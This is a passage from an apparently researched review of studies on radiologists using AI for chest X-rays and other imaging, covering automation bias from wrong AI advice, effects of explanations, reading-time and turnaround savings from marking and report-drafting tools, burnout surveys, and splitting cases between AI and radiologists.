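The order of the sessions could also explain the result. The box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, and by then they may have remembered some of them or become more sceptical of AI. For false alarms, the drop from 86.0% to 80.5% could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the box helps with correct flags is stronger. Radiologists followed up more of the correctly flagged cancers when a box showed where to look, and that comparison included 41 cancers instead of four, although the order of the sessions could have affected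 it too.

### A result that nobody would keep

When radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI result, they ordered CTs for 80.5% of the false alarms instead of 86.0%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about two readings out of 40. Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but this difference is not statistically significant. The researchers varied the order of these two sessions, so practice is a less likely explanation here than it is for the effect of the box.

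A radiologist who expects the AI's opinion to stay on file may fear that contradicting it will count against them in a lawsuit, and the verdicts of mock jurors suggest that this fear is realistic. The researchers expect a larger effect in hospitals, because nobody could sue over a reading in the experiment. Deleting the AI's results might ease the fear, but the hospital would lose the record it needs to find out which disagreements were real misses, as with the 53 cancer patients in LungIMPACT whose X-rays only the AI had called abnormal.

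### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

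| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate on mammograms with incorrect AI suggestions than on those with correct ones. The comparison includes no readings without AI, so it is unclear how much of that gap the wrong suggestions caused. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to categorise, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. The accuracy measure is also strict, since a rating counts as wrong even if it is one category off and the woman would have received the same care.

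The differences between the groups are more informative, because everyone saw the same kinds of errors. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still for fewer than half of the mammograms. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

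It is hard to judge how far the result applies to a real product, because the study's design could have made the radiologists either more or less trusting than usual. The program's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them good reason to trust it. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and an attentive reader might have noticed and become more careful than a hospital radiologist would be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from single studies and simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

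### Misses seem harder to resist than false alarms

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked readers' eyes as they read 60 screening mammograms with and without AI. On the 14 mammograms where the AI missed the cancer, readers' sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less on these images when they had the AI, which is consistent with a less thorough search. Correct AI results did not change how they looked at the images.

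On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, however, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of these women compared with 21% without it. The reason is not obvious. The low figure without AI means that these images looked suspicious to readers even without the AI's marks. Perhaps a mark in the wrong place focuses readers on that spot, and once they dismiss it, they clear the whole image. Eye tracking did show slightly quicker looks at these images with AI. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same research, reports an average pause of 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without.

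Other evidence on false alarms comes from a commercial program's real mistakes. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers in Munich examine 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On ten of the scans, the program raised at least one false alarm for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that the spot the program flagged was normal in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they were certain in only seven and recommended 21 follow-up MR scans instead of nine. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

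Experienced readers resisted false alarms in the mammography and aneurysm studies but not in the chest X-ray experiment. One reason may be that they had more cause to believe the flags in the chest X-ray experiment, where cancer was present in 41 of the 49 X-rays that the invented AI flagged as abnormal. At a prevalence of 1%, only about one in 20 of the same AI's flags would be correct, so radiologists would have good reason to reject most of them.

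The label "normal", by contrast, was wrong for four of 41 X-rays in the experiment, roughly one in ten, but would be wrong only about once in 900 at the lower prevalence. A radiologist could rely on it for months without harm and have no reason to become more careful. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often hospital radiologists accept false alarms, but there is less reason to think it exaggerates how often they accept misses. Many of the Munich readers already assumed that a commercial aneurysm program must be highly sensitive, and they worried little about what it might overlook.

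If the AI's misses do more damage than its false alarms, that is an argument for a lower threshold, and the eye-tracking study's abstract recommends setting thresholds with this in mind. But a lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which inexperienced readers are worse at rejecting.

### Explanations make correct and incorrect advice more convincing

Software developers often propose having the AI explain its conclusions as a safeguard, on the theory that a radiologist who sees its reasoning can tell when that reasoning is bad. A 2024 experiment tested two kinds of explanation on chest X-rays with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. Each physician read eight X-rays on a website and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two.

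Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a global explanation, a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the box were right 92.8% of the time and those who saw the example 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with the example, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

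Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box (about 19 seconds, compared with 23), and they agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The box seems to have made the advice more convincing but no easier to judge. More convincing advice still helps overall if the AI is usually right.

Wrong advice had a very large effect under both explanations. The table combines the results under both for four of the X-rays. A hiatus hernia is a part of the stomach that has pushed up into the chest.

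| What the X-ray showed | Physicians right after correct advice | Wrong advice | Physicians right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | 92% | Pneumonia | 30% |
| Hiatus hernia | 88% | Normal | 21% |
| Left pneumothorax | 93% | Pneumonia | 19% |
| Rib fracture | 54% | Lung nodule | 14% |

The physicians who got wrong advice about a given X-ray were chosen at random, so harder cases can't explain the gap. That makes these comparisons fairer than the ones from the mammography experiment. But the physicians took part online for a $10 gift card and could accept the AI's text with one click, so some may have put in less effort than they would for a patient.

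In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MR images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step version clearly helped, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI. These results may not apply to chest X-rays, since the cases used other types of imaging.

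The researchers conclude that reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning and in 25% to 31% when they saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning gave no extra protection over a diagnosis alone. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

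Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did badly because five named options look complete, so the reader stops thinking of a sixth. This may also matter for draft reports.

Smaller studies have had conflicting results on whether explanations help experts recognize an AI's mistakes. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), medical experts saw an AI's pneumothorax diagnoses explained with similar images, and they endorsed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts trusted a wrong prediction more if it came with an explanation. A larger experiment used a deliberately biased AI, which lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, adding explanations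 raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises a finding from outside medicine that may explain some of this. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A box around a supposed pneumothorax meets this condition because the radiologist can look for the edge of the lung there. But when the AI misses an abnormality, there is no marked region to check, and the radiologist has to search the whole image again.

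### Reading first, showing uncertainty and training

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. In one study of X-ray interpretation, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's decision and heat map, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. These losses are much smaller than the roughly 30-point rise in missed cancers in the chest X-ray experiment. Committing to an answer first may partly explain the difference, but the images and readers were also different.

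Looking at the X-ray before seeing the advice seems to give physicians little protection against wrong advice if they don't commit to a diagnosis first. In the 2024 experiment, physicians had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, but nobody asked them to write down a diagnosis at that point. When the advice was wrong, only a quarter of their final diagnoses were right.

Radiologists who read the X-ray before seeing the AI's result may be less influenced by its good advice as well as its bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect if they came after. The Dutch double-reading system avoids part of the problem by checking the finished report. As the European Society of Radiology points out, this also avoids interrupting a reading that is usually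 very short. The system raises no alert when it finds nothing, so it can't lead a radiologist to drop a finding, but radiologists who rely on it to catch what they miss might still search less carefully.

Dratsch has suggested that it might help to show users the AI's confidence, teach them how the system reaches its results, and make them feel accountable for their decisions (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). In the chest X-ray experiment, however, radiologists who expected a permanent record were, if anything, more likely to give in to the AI. The effect of accountability may therefore depend on whether radiologists feel answerable for the diagnosis or for disagreeing with the AI.

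The simulated AI in the 2024 experiment displayed a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, but the researchers chose it at random. The figure was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment can't show whether an informative one would help. It does show that people react to the number differently. With correct advice, radiologists did better with a box than with an example image only when the stated confidence was low, and other physicians only when it was high. Even a real probability is useful only to someone who knows how to combine it with their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues displayed real probabilities, and their radiologists still became less accurate when the AI was unsure.

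General education about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. An alternative would be to train readers on a particular product's mistakes. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, readers started with examples in which the AI was always right, so they learned to trust it without learning when to doubt it. A hospital that introduces software by demonstrating its successes gives readers much the same training.

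Even accurate knowledge of a product's weaknesses can go out of date. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

### How radiologists can trust the AI too little and still be misled

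These results are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give the AI less weight than their own opinion, although the two seem to conflict. Planted-error experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight across all cases.

Suppose 100 X-rays show an abnormality. The AI detects 90 of them and a radiologist working alone detects 80. The numbers are invented.

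| | X-rays | Detected by the radiologist alone | Detected by the radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detects the abnormality | 90 | 74 | 78 |
| AI misses it | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 82 |

The AI correctly flags 16 abnormalities that the radiologist would have missed, but the radiologist accepts only four of them. This is too little trust, since copying the AI every time would have led to 90 detections instead of 82. The radiologist also gives up two of the six abnormalities that they would have found alone and the AI missed. A planted-error experiment would measure only the cases the AI missed, find that sensitivity had dropped from 60% to 40%, and report automation bias. A study of average performance would find a gain of two detections and report that the radiologist had missed most of the possible benefit from the AI.

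The real experiments show both effects. In the chest X-ray experiment, each radiologist missed at most about 1.2 more of the 45 cancers because of the wrong "normal" labels. Detecting three percentage points more of the other 41 would have offset that. In the aneurysm study, false alarms misled the inexperienced readers, yet their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI. In the 2024 experiment, physicians who followed wrong advice about most X-rays often failed to report the rib fracture when the AI had correctly pointed it out.

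Following wrong advice also doesn't prove that a radiologist trusts the AI too much. In the chest X-ray experiment, 37 of the 41 "normal" labels were correct, so a radiologist who was unsure about a faint shadow would usually have been right to accept the label, but would sometimes have missed a cancer. To show that radiologists give the AI too much weight, a study has to compare them with a perfect reasoner, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Double counting can also mislead a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight.

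How researchers present the AI probably explains some of the remaining difference. A spoken verdict of "normal" from a program with a good reputation is harder to discount than a probability on a screen.

A wrong opinion from an AI is not necessarily more persuasive than one from a colleague. In breast screening, a second reader often reviews the first reader's decision. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared what second readers did when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. If the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when it had come from the AI. Greater scepticism helped the second readers reject the AI's errors, but it also led them to dismiss a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. A hospital that simply told its radiologists to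 trust the AI less could expect both effects.

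## Does checking the AI save radiologists time?

AI saves a radiologist time only if it cuts more time from searching the image and writing the report than the radiologist spends judging its output. The result also depends on which time a study measures. Reading time is how long a radiologist spends on one X-ray, usually from opening the image to finishing the report. Turnaround time runs from taking the X-ray to finishing the report, and most of it is usually waiting. Total workload is all the hours the department's radiologists work, including time spent on second opinions and on the CT scans that follow from an X-ray.

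One of these can fall while another doesn't. Prioritisation can get an urgent report out sooner even if nobody reads any faster. Reading time can fall while total workload rises, if the faster readings lead to more CTs. And when a department is working close to its limit, a small change in reading time can have a large effect on turnaround. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one radiologist, X-rays arriving at random and reading times that vary widely, the average turnaround in hours is

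1 ÷ (*m* − *a*),

where *m* is the number of X-rays the radiologist can read per hour and *a* is the number that arrive. Suppose 27 arrive each hour and each takes two minutes on average, so that the radiologist can read 30. The average turnaround is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. If AI cuts reading time by 10%, the radiologist can read 33.3 per hour and the turnaround drops to 9.5 minutes. The radiologist has saved 12 seconds per X-ray, and patients wait less than half as long. But if X-rays are waiting because nobody is on duty overnight, the same 12 seconds will make almost no difference.

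### Software that marks findings

In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 experienced radiologists during routine work at a South Korean hospital. The hospital hid the output of Lunit's AI software in September and November 2021 and showed it in October and December. The computer system logged the reading time for each of 18,680 chest X-rays.

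| X-rays | Average reading time without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| AI found nothing | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| AI flagged something | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
| Outpatients | 14.3 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Intensive care patients | 15.4 seconds | 16.3 seconds |

The saving came entirely from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. The small increases in reading time for flagged X-rays and intensive care patients could easily be due to chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that a negative result reassures radiologists, while a flag requires them to judge it and describe what they see. Nodules seem to require the most judgment. Reading time rose with the AI's nodule score, by about 1.7 seconds per 10 points when radiologists could see the score and 1 second when they couldn't.

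The overall saving of 1.5 seconds is probably a slight overestimate. According to the software, 44.5% of the X-rays had an abnormality in the months without AI, compared with 37.4% in the months with it. The radiologists could see the scores in their worklist, so they may have picked easier cases. With the same mix in both periods, the saving would have been about 1.2 seconds. The researchers also left out 2,472 readings that took longer than 51 seconds, 12% of the total, because an interruption might have caused the delay. Some of those were presumably difficult X-rays, on which checking the AI could have taken longest. The researchers didn't measure accuracy.

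Even taken at face value, the saving of 1.5 seconds per X-ray is small. It totals 3.8 hours across the 9,109 X-rays that radiologists read with AI, or about 20 minutes per radiologist over two months.

In another Korean study, however, Kim and colleagues reported that the median reading time rose from 14 seconds to 19 when three health-check centres introduced an earlier version of the same company's software. Their radiologists became slower on normal X-rays and faster on abnormal ones, the reverse of the hospital's pattern. Shin and colleagues attributed the difference to healthier patients and to the older version, which covered three findings and didn't show a separate score for each. Neither study was randomised, so changes in staff or routine could also have contributed.

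Savings are much larger in tests. In an experiment that Shin and colleagues cite, AI cut six radiologists' average time per X-ray from 24 seconds to 12 across 228 X-rays. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a contest in which 111 radiologists took about 66 seconds per X-ray without AI and 39 with it. They also scored slightly higher with AI. But they read 50 X-rays without AI first, then a different 50 with it, so practice or easier cases could explain part of the gain. In Lemke's comparison of four products, three of five readers became faster with AI.

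The broader evidence is less encouraging. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department where AI made no significant difference to the efficiency of chest X-ray reading. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency across all kinds of medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time found a reduction, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or possible conflicts of interest.

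### Software that drafts the report

A draft report could save more time than a heat map because it leaves the radiologist less to write. The largest test of a drafting model in ordinary practice was at Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago hospital system. Huang and colleagues compared 23,960 reports, half of them written with a draft and 82% of them on chest X-rays. Reports took an average of 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 without, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the saving could be as small as 8 seconds or as large as 51. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change in reporting time.

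The researchers put the total saving at "over 63 documentation hours", but 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports comes to 98 hours. The higher figure also fits their other estimate, that the work would need 67 shifts instead of 79. In HealthDay (2025), one of the researchers says the tool "doubled our efficiency", and the article mentions gains of up to 40% for some radiologists. Doubling efficiency would halve the time per report, which is more than three times the average saving. Northwestern holds two patents on the technology.

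Accuracy didn't noticeably suffer. Besides the peer review of 800 reports, Huang and colleagues counted how often radiologists later corrected a signed report. There were 16 corrections among the 11,980 reports written without drafts and 17 among the 11,980 written with them. This count is only weak evidence about accuracy, because it misses errors that nobody noticed.

A reader study in the review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found a much larger saving. With AI drafts, the average reading time for a chest X-ray fell 42%, from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, and the readers' sensitivity improved for some findings. The study was linked to the software's developer. AI drafts saved a larger share of reading time in the test than in routine work, as did software that marks findings.

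Smaller studies suggest that individual radiologists' results differ widely from the average. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* timed three radiologists writing reports with suggestions from a model. One became 27% faster, one 11% faster and one 9% slower, and only the first change was statistically significant. Overall, writing time fell by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. The time saved depended on how often the radiologists accepted the suggestions.

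*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested how drafts that sometimes contain errors affect reporting time, using chest CT scans rather than X-rays. One radiologist and two residents reported 20 scans, starting from either a standard normal template or a draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to produce the drafts from the original reports and put one to three errors in half of them. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft, but one reader's average time rose from 947 seconds to 1,015.

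An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report written with a draft and 0.38 per report written without one. That is about eight errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, far too few to show that the drafts were safe. Only about 15 of the reports started from a draft with planted errors. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would help a reader check an invented finding but not notice a missing one. Several of the researchers worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

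AI drafts may help less experienced radiologists write better reports. In a prospective study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports scored an average of 4.36 for quality with AI drafts and 4.12 without. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised the reports.

### How good a draft has to be

A draft saves time only if the radiologist can use most of it. Amy Hong, a thoracic radiologist interviewed by RSNA, cites a study in which thoracic radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-generated chest X-ray reports without changes. She warns that revising a report can be as much work as writing one, or more. When she compared four models, radiologists found 28% to 67% of drafts acceptable, depending on the model.

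Suppose writing a report from scratch takes 60 seconds and checking an acceptable draft takes 40 (both times are hypothetical). If 64% of drafts are acceptable, the radiologist saves time as long as correcting the others takes less than 96 seconds each on average. If only 28% are acceptable, the limit drops to 68 seconds. A radiologist who has to delete an invented finding, look for it in earlier images and rewrite the conclusion could easily exceed that.

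The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, though. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of reports by radiologists. If radiologists reject more than a quarter of their colleagues' reports, many of the changes they make to AI drafts must be matters of judgement or style. The readers judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed a finding.

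### A tenfold drop in turnaround at Changi

The largest reduction in turnaround time comes from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where Sridharan and colleagues combined prioritisation with a tool that builds the report from the AI's findings. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays with AI. The average time to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82 (the table gives medians).

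| AI's priority level | X-rays | Reading time without AI | Reading time with AI | Time to report without AI | Time to report with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 3 min | 1.9 min | 563 min | 19 min |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 min | 0.9 min | 700 min | 53 min |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 2 min | 0.6 min | 684 min | 65 min |
| Normal | 415 | 2 min | 0.2 min | 672 min | 64 min |

However, Sridharan and colleagues measured "time to report" from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so it leaves out any wait between the X-ray and the session. They caution against treating it as a patient's waiting time.

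Faster reading can't account for most of the drop either. Split among eight radiologists, 1,054 X-rays come to about 132 each. Even at four minutes per X-ray, a radiologist working without a break would have finished in under nine hours, and the average X-ray would have been ready after about four and a half hours. The actual average was more than 14 hours. The first session took place during routine work, so other duties or time off between readings probably filled much of it. In the second, the radiologists may have worked through a saved list with fewer interruptions.

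Several other things changed along with the AI. The AI session always came second, so the radiologists had seen every X-ray before and may have remembered some of them. The hospital's image archive timed the first session, apparently in whole minutes, while the AI platform timed the second in seconds. The radiologists also had to use the report-building tool in the second session, so any time saved by a faster template can't be separated from the effect of the AI's findings. The researchers didn't assess accuracy.

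The evidence for a change in reading order is more convincing. Without AI, critical X-rays waited about as long as normal ones. With it, radiologists finished them in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 64 for normal ones, although there were only 28 critical cases. Earlier reports didn't lead to earlier cancer diagnoses in LungIMPACT, but a large pneumothorax is more urgent and can't wait weeks for a CT appointment. The Chicago alert for unexpected pneumothorax was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Huang and colleagues describe one patient with a large pneumothorax whom the emergency department sent home and called back six hours later. Because the alert ran silently, they could only estimate how much time it might save.

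### Rejecting flags takes time

In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings on 492 X-rays, 46.7% of the total. The AI had classed 415 of the X-rays as normal. If the triage and the report tool used the same thresholds, those 415 had no findings to remove, and the radiologists removed at least one finding on 77% of the 639 flagged X-rays. They still finished quickly, which suggests that a single click is often enough to dismiss a false alarm.

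Some false alarms are harder to rule out. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down because radiologists have to work out which detections are real. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey about software for head CT scans, 33.8% of radiologists thought the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits.

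In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), staff in Glasgow described working with qXR, the chest X-ray program from LungIMPACT. Three radiologists said it slowed their reading, in one comparison from 1,500 X-rays a week to 1,400. One radiologist had set aside X-rays of young people for a colleague's opinion only because the AI had flagged the area around the lung root as abnormal. The radiologist would otherwise have reported them as normal. The log would record a short delay for that radiologist but would not include the colleague's time.

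Fear of lawsuits adds more work. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm from the AI.

Extra CT scans could matter more than any of this. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, reporting a chest CT without a draft took a median of 573 seconds. At that rate, one unnecessary CT would cancel the 1.5-second saving on about 380 X-rays, or the Chicago saving on about 20. Two of the pilot's three readers were residents, and an experienced radiologist would probably be faster, but a CT would still take far longer than the AI saves on a single X-ray. A study that times only the X-rays would leave out this extra work. But the work is worthwhile if the CT finds an early cancer.

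Few studies have measured total workload directly. In *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, a survey about CT screening, half of those who answered said AI hadn't changed their workload and 32.4% said AI had reduced it. These are impressions, and only 56 people completed the whole survey.

### Burnout among radiologists who use AI often

The largest survey found more burnout among radiologists who regularly used AI than among other radiologists, the opposite of what might be expected if AI substantially reduced their workload. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists at hospitals across China in 2023. They counted someone as burned out if a standard questionnaire showed a high level of emotional exhaustion or of detachment from patients. After adjustment for differences between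 the groups, 40.9% of regular AI users and 38.6% of the others were burned out.

The difference in burnout was small, but it was larger among radiologists who used AI more often. Compared with radiologists who rarely or never used AI, the odds of burnout were 17% higher among those who used it regularly and 39% higher among those who used it consistently. The link was strongest among radiologists who had little knowledge of AI, little confidence in it or no wish to use it. The survey covered all kinds of imaging, and only 38% of respondents worked mainly with X-rays.

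Liu and colleagues' survey doesn't show that AI causes burnout. The radiologists who used AI read a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the others, and worked longer weeks. The study adjusted for workload, but only with a rough score, so workload may still explain part of the association. Hospitals may also buy AI because their radiologists are already overloaded, and exhausted radiologists may rely on it more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a survey at a single point in time can't determine whether AI use leads to burnout or the reverse.

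By contrast, radiologists in a second Chinese survey, which Parikh and Lexa describe, reported less burnout if they had used AI for longer. Both results could be right, because the first survey asked how often people used AI and the second asked how long they had been using it. Radiologists may adapt over the years, or those worn out by the software may have stopped using it or left their jobs. Parikh and Lexa consider the evidence inconclusive, and Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, call it fragmented. Hospitals don't yet have good reason to buy AI to reduce burnout.

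### Is a fast check still an independent look?

Radiologists protect patients from the AI's mistakes only by looking for things the AI didn't find. In the Korean hospital, they saved time only on X-rays where the AI had found nothing. Those X-rays include the ones with cancers that the AI missed completely. The experiments with planted errors suggest that radiologists find it particularly hard to overrule the AI when it wrongly calls an X-ray normal.

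At the invented hospital described at the start, the AI leaves 892 of 1,000 X-rays unflagged, and one of those 892 shows a cancer. If the radiologist spends 2.2 seconds less on each unflagged X-ray, that saves about 33 minutes in total. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much less likely the radiologist is to find the cancer. Neither the Korean nor the Singapore study measured this.

Radiologists who read faster don't necessarily search less carefully. In Singapore the median time for a normal X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, but much of the time saved may have been typing, because the tool supplied a finished normal report. Experienced radiologists can also read a normal chest X-ray very quickly without help, and the Korean average was 13 seconds. The log doesn't separate time spent looking from time spent writing.

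Sridharan and colleagues take the many AI findings that radiologists removed as evidence that they stayed vigilant. The removals show that the radiologists judged the AI's findings, but give little evidence of whether they looked for others. In only 33 X-rays (3.1%), they added a finding that the AI had missed. That could mean the AI missed little or that the radiologists stopped searching. The same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays without AI, so the researchers could have investigated this by examining any findings that appeared in the first report but not in the second.

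The same doubt applies to the 64% of drafts that radiologists accepted unchanged. An unchanged draft may be correct, or the radiologist may have overlooked an error in it. Hospitals could test for this by occasionally planting errors in drafts, as the CT pilot did, and correcting any that radiologists miss before the report goes out.

Radiologists could also finish their own reading before they see the AI's, as in the Dutch double-reading system. They would then lose the time saved on normal X-rays and have to review alerts as well. In the Netherlands, the review took about three seconds per alert and 4.4 hours in total, or 0.6 seconds for every X-ray the system checked. Korean radiologists saved 1.5 seconds per X-ray by seeing the AI's output from the start. Losing that saving and reviewing the alerts would together add about two seconds per X-ray. A more careful review would take longer.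 With drafted reports the added time would be much greater, because a radiologist who writes the report before seeing the draft loses the whole saving of about 29 seconds.

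## Which chest X-rays could be reported without a radiologist?

A hospital could divide chest X-rays between the AI and a radiologist instead of having both read every one. It would accept the AI's reading when the software's confidence is very high, and a radiologist would read the rest. Radiologists would spend no time checking the easy cases, and the AI couldn't mislead them about those cases. But no radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes on the X-rays it read alone.

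### When a reading is worth $10

Agarwal and colleagues used the readings from their experiment with 227 radiologists to work out who should decide which cases. For each level of CheXpert's score, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the score. The best choice has the lowest expected cost per patient, which is

*m* × (chance of a miss + ½ × chance of a false alarm) + cost of the radiologist's time,

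where *m* is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. A false alarm counts half as much as a miss because the participants' own treatment recommendations implied roughly that trade-off. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, about what the researchers paid, and the AI costs nothing.

The main results are for airspace opacity. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. At $100 per miss, a $10 radiologist reading is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one miss, or two false alarms, for every ten patients. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100 patients, so on average the AI would have to make nearly twice as many errors for their readings to be worth the cost.

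Most people would put the cost of a missed pneumonia above $100. If that cost is set so high that the $10 for a radiologist's time no longer matters, radiologists are involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's score. The AI decides the other 49% because its errors on those cases were smaller than the radiologists'. Compared with sending every patient to a radiologist, this division would reduce errors and save an average of $4.90 per patient.

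Few cases go to radiologists who see the AI's score, because the AI alone or a radiologist without the score usually does better. When the score was below 20%, seeing it made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the score was in the middle of the scale, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but seeing the score made them less accurate. This division of cases therefore holds only while radiologists misjudge the AI's evidence. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would read many more cases with the AI once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because that radiologist would have reached the same decisions.

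The analysis considers one finding at a time, whereas a normal report has to rule out all of them. If the AI could settle 49% of cases for each of three unrelated findings, it could settle all three on only about 12% of X-rays. The share would be higher in practice because real findings overlap. But a radiologist who still has to open the image to look for a pneumothorax saves little work by letting the AI check for an opacity.

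Agarwal and colleagues also assume that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they did in the experiment, where the cases weren't sorted. On a sorted worklist, an X-ray's presence would hint that the AI was unsure about it. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal chest could lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that reading only difficult cases would tire them. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in. Sorting could also help radiologists find abnormalities, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

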